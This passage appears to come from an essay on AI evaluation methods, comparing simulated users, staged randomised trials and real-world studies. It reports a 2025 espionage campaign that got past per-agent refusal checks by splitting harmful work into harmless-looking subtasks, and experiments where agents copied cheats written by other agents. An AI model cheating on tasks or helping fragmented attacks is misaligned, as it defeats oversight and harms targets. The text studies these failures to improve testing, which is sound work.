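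AI agents can do harm together even if no single agent's work looks wrong. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how a hacking group used Claude for espionage in 2025 by dividing the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks for separate agents. A test of whether each agent refuses harmful requests would miss this, because each subtask looks harmless on its own.

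### Simulated users, staged trials and real use

If software could stand in for users, testers could measure relational qualities as easily as capabilities. Bean and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play the patients. The simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and their results were far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on this measure, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. The simulated patients' success at naming conditions did not predict real people's success. Exam questions on the same illnesses predicted real people's results no better than the simulation did.

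A more recent model might play a patient more convincingly. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* argues that simulations of tasks with a definite goal already match results with real people, but it relies on earlier work for this claim and doesn't repeat the comparison. The two findings may be compatible. Someone booking a flight knows what to ask for, whereas a patient often doesn't know which symptom matters. A simulated patient who has read the whole case may mention the right one too readily.

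Simulated colleagues seem more promising, because AI agents deal with each other in text that testers can reproduce exactly. In many of Vaid's experiments, the "team" was a planted record. But agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, and copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. An evaluator who wrote the teammates' work by hand would have greatly underestimated how often agents copy cheats from each other.

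Simulations are therefore useful for finding faults, such as a failure to ask questions, but they give poor estimates of how often people will come to harm. Testers need human participants to estimate that. Bean and colleagues recommend moving from written scenarios to more realistic conditions as systems succeed. The trials with Fitbit users and Chinese hospital patients show that researchers can run randomised trials within a working service. A standard could specify who takes part, what the control group uses, which outcomes count and how long the trial lasts. The four-week experiment suggests that one session is too short to test a companion chatbot.

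Staged trials have limits, which support the opposing view that only real use can show whether an AI has these qualities. The Kenyan researchers estimated that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. No trial before release will last long enough to show how an AI companion affects someone over five years, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times.

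But a study of real use can be just as inconclusive if it has no comparison group. Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for about a year and still could not tell whether the chatbots had made them less happy. A health service could avoid this by planning to introduce the assistant in randomly chosen clinics first, then comparing hospital records from those clinics with records from the rest. If every clinic gets the assistant on the same day, the service can never make that comparison.
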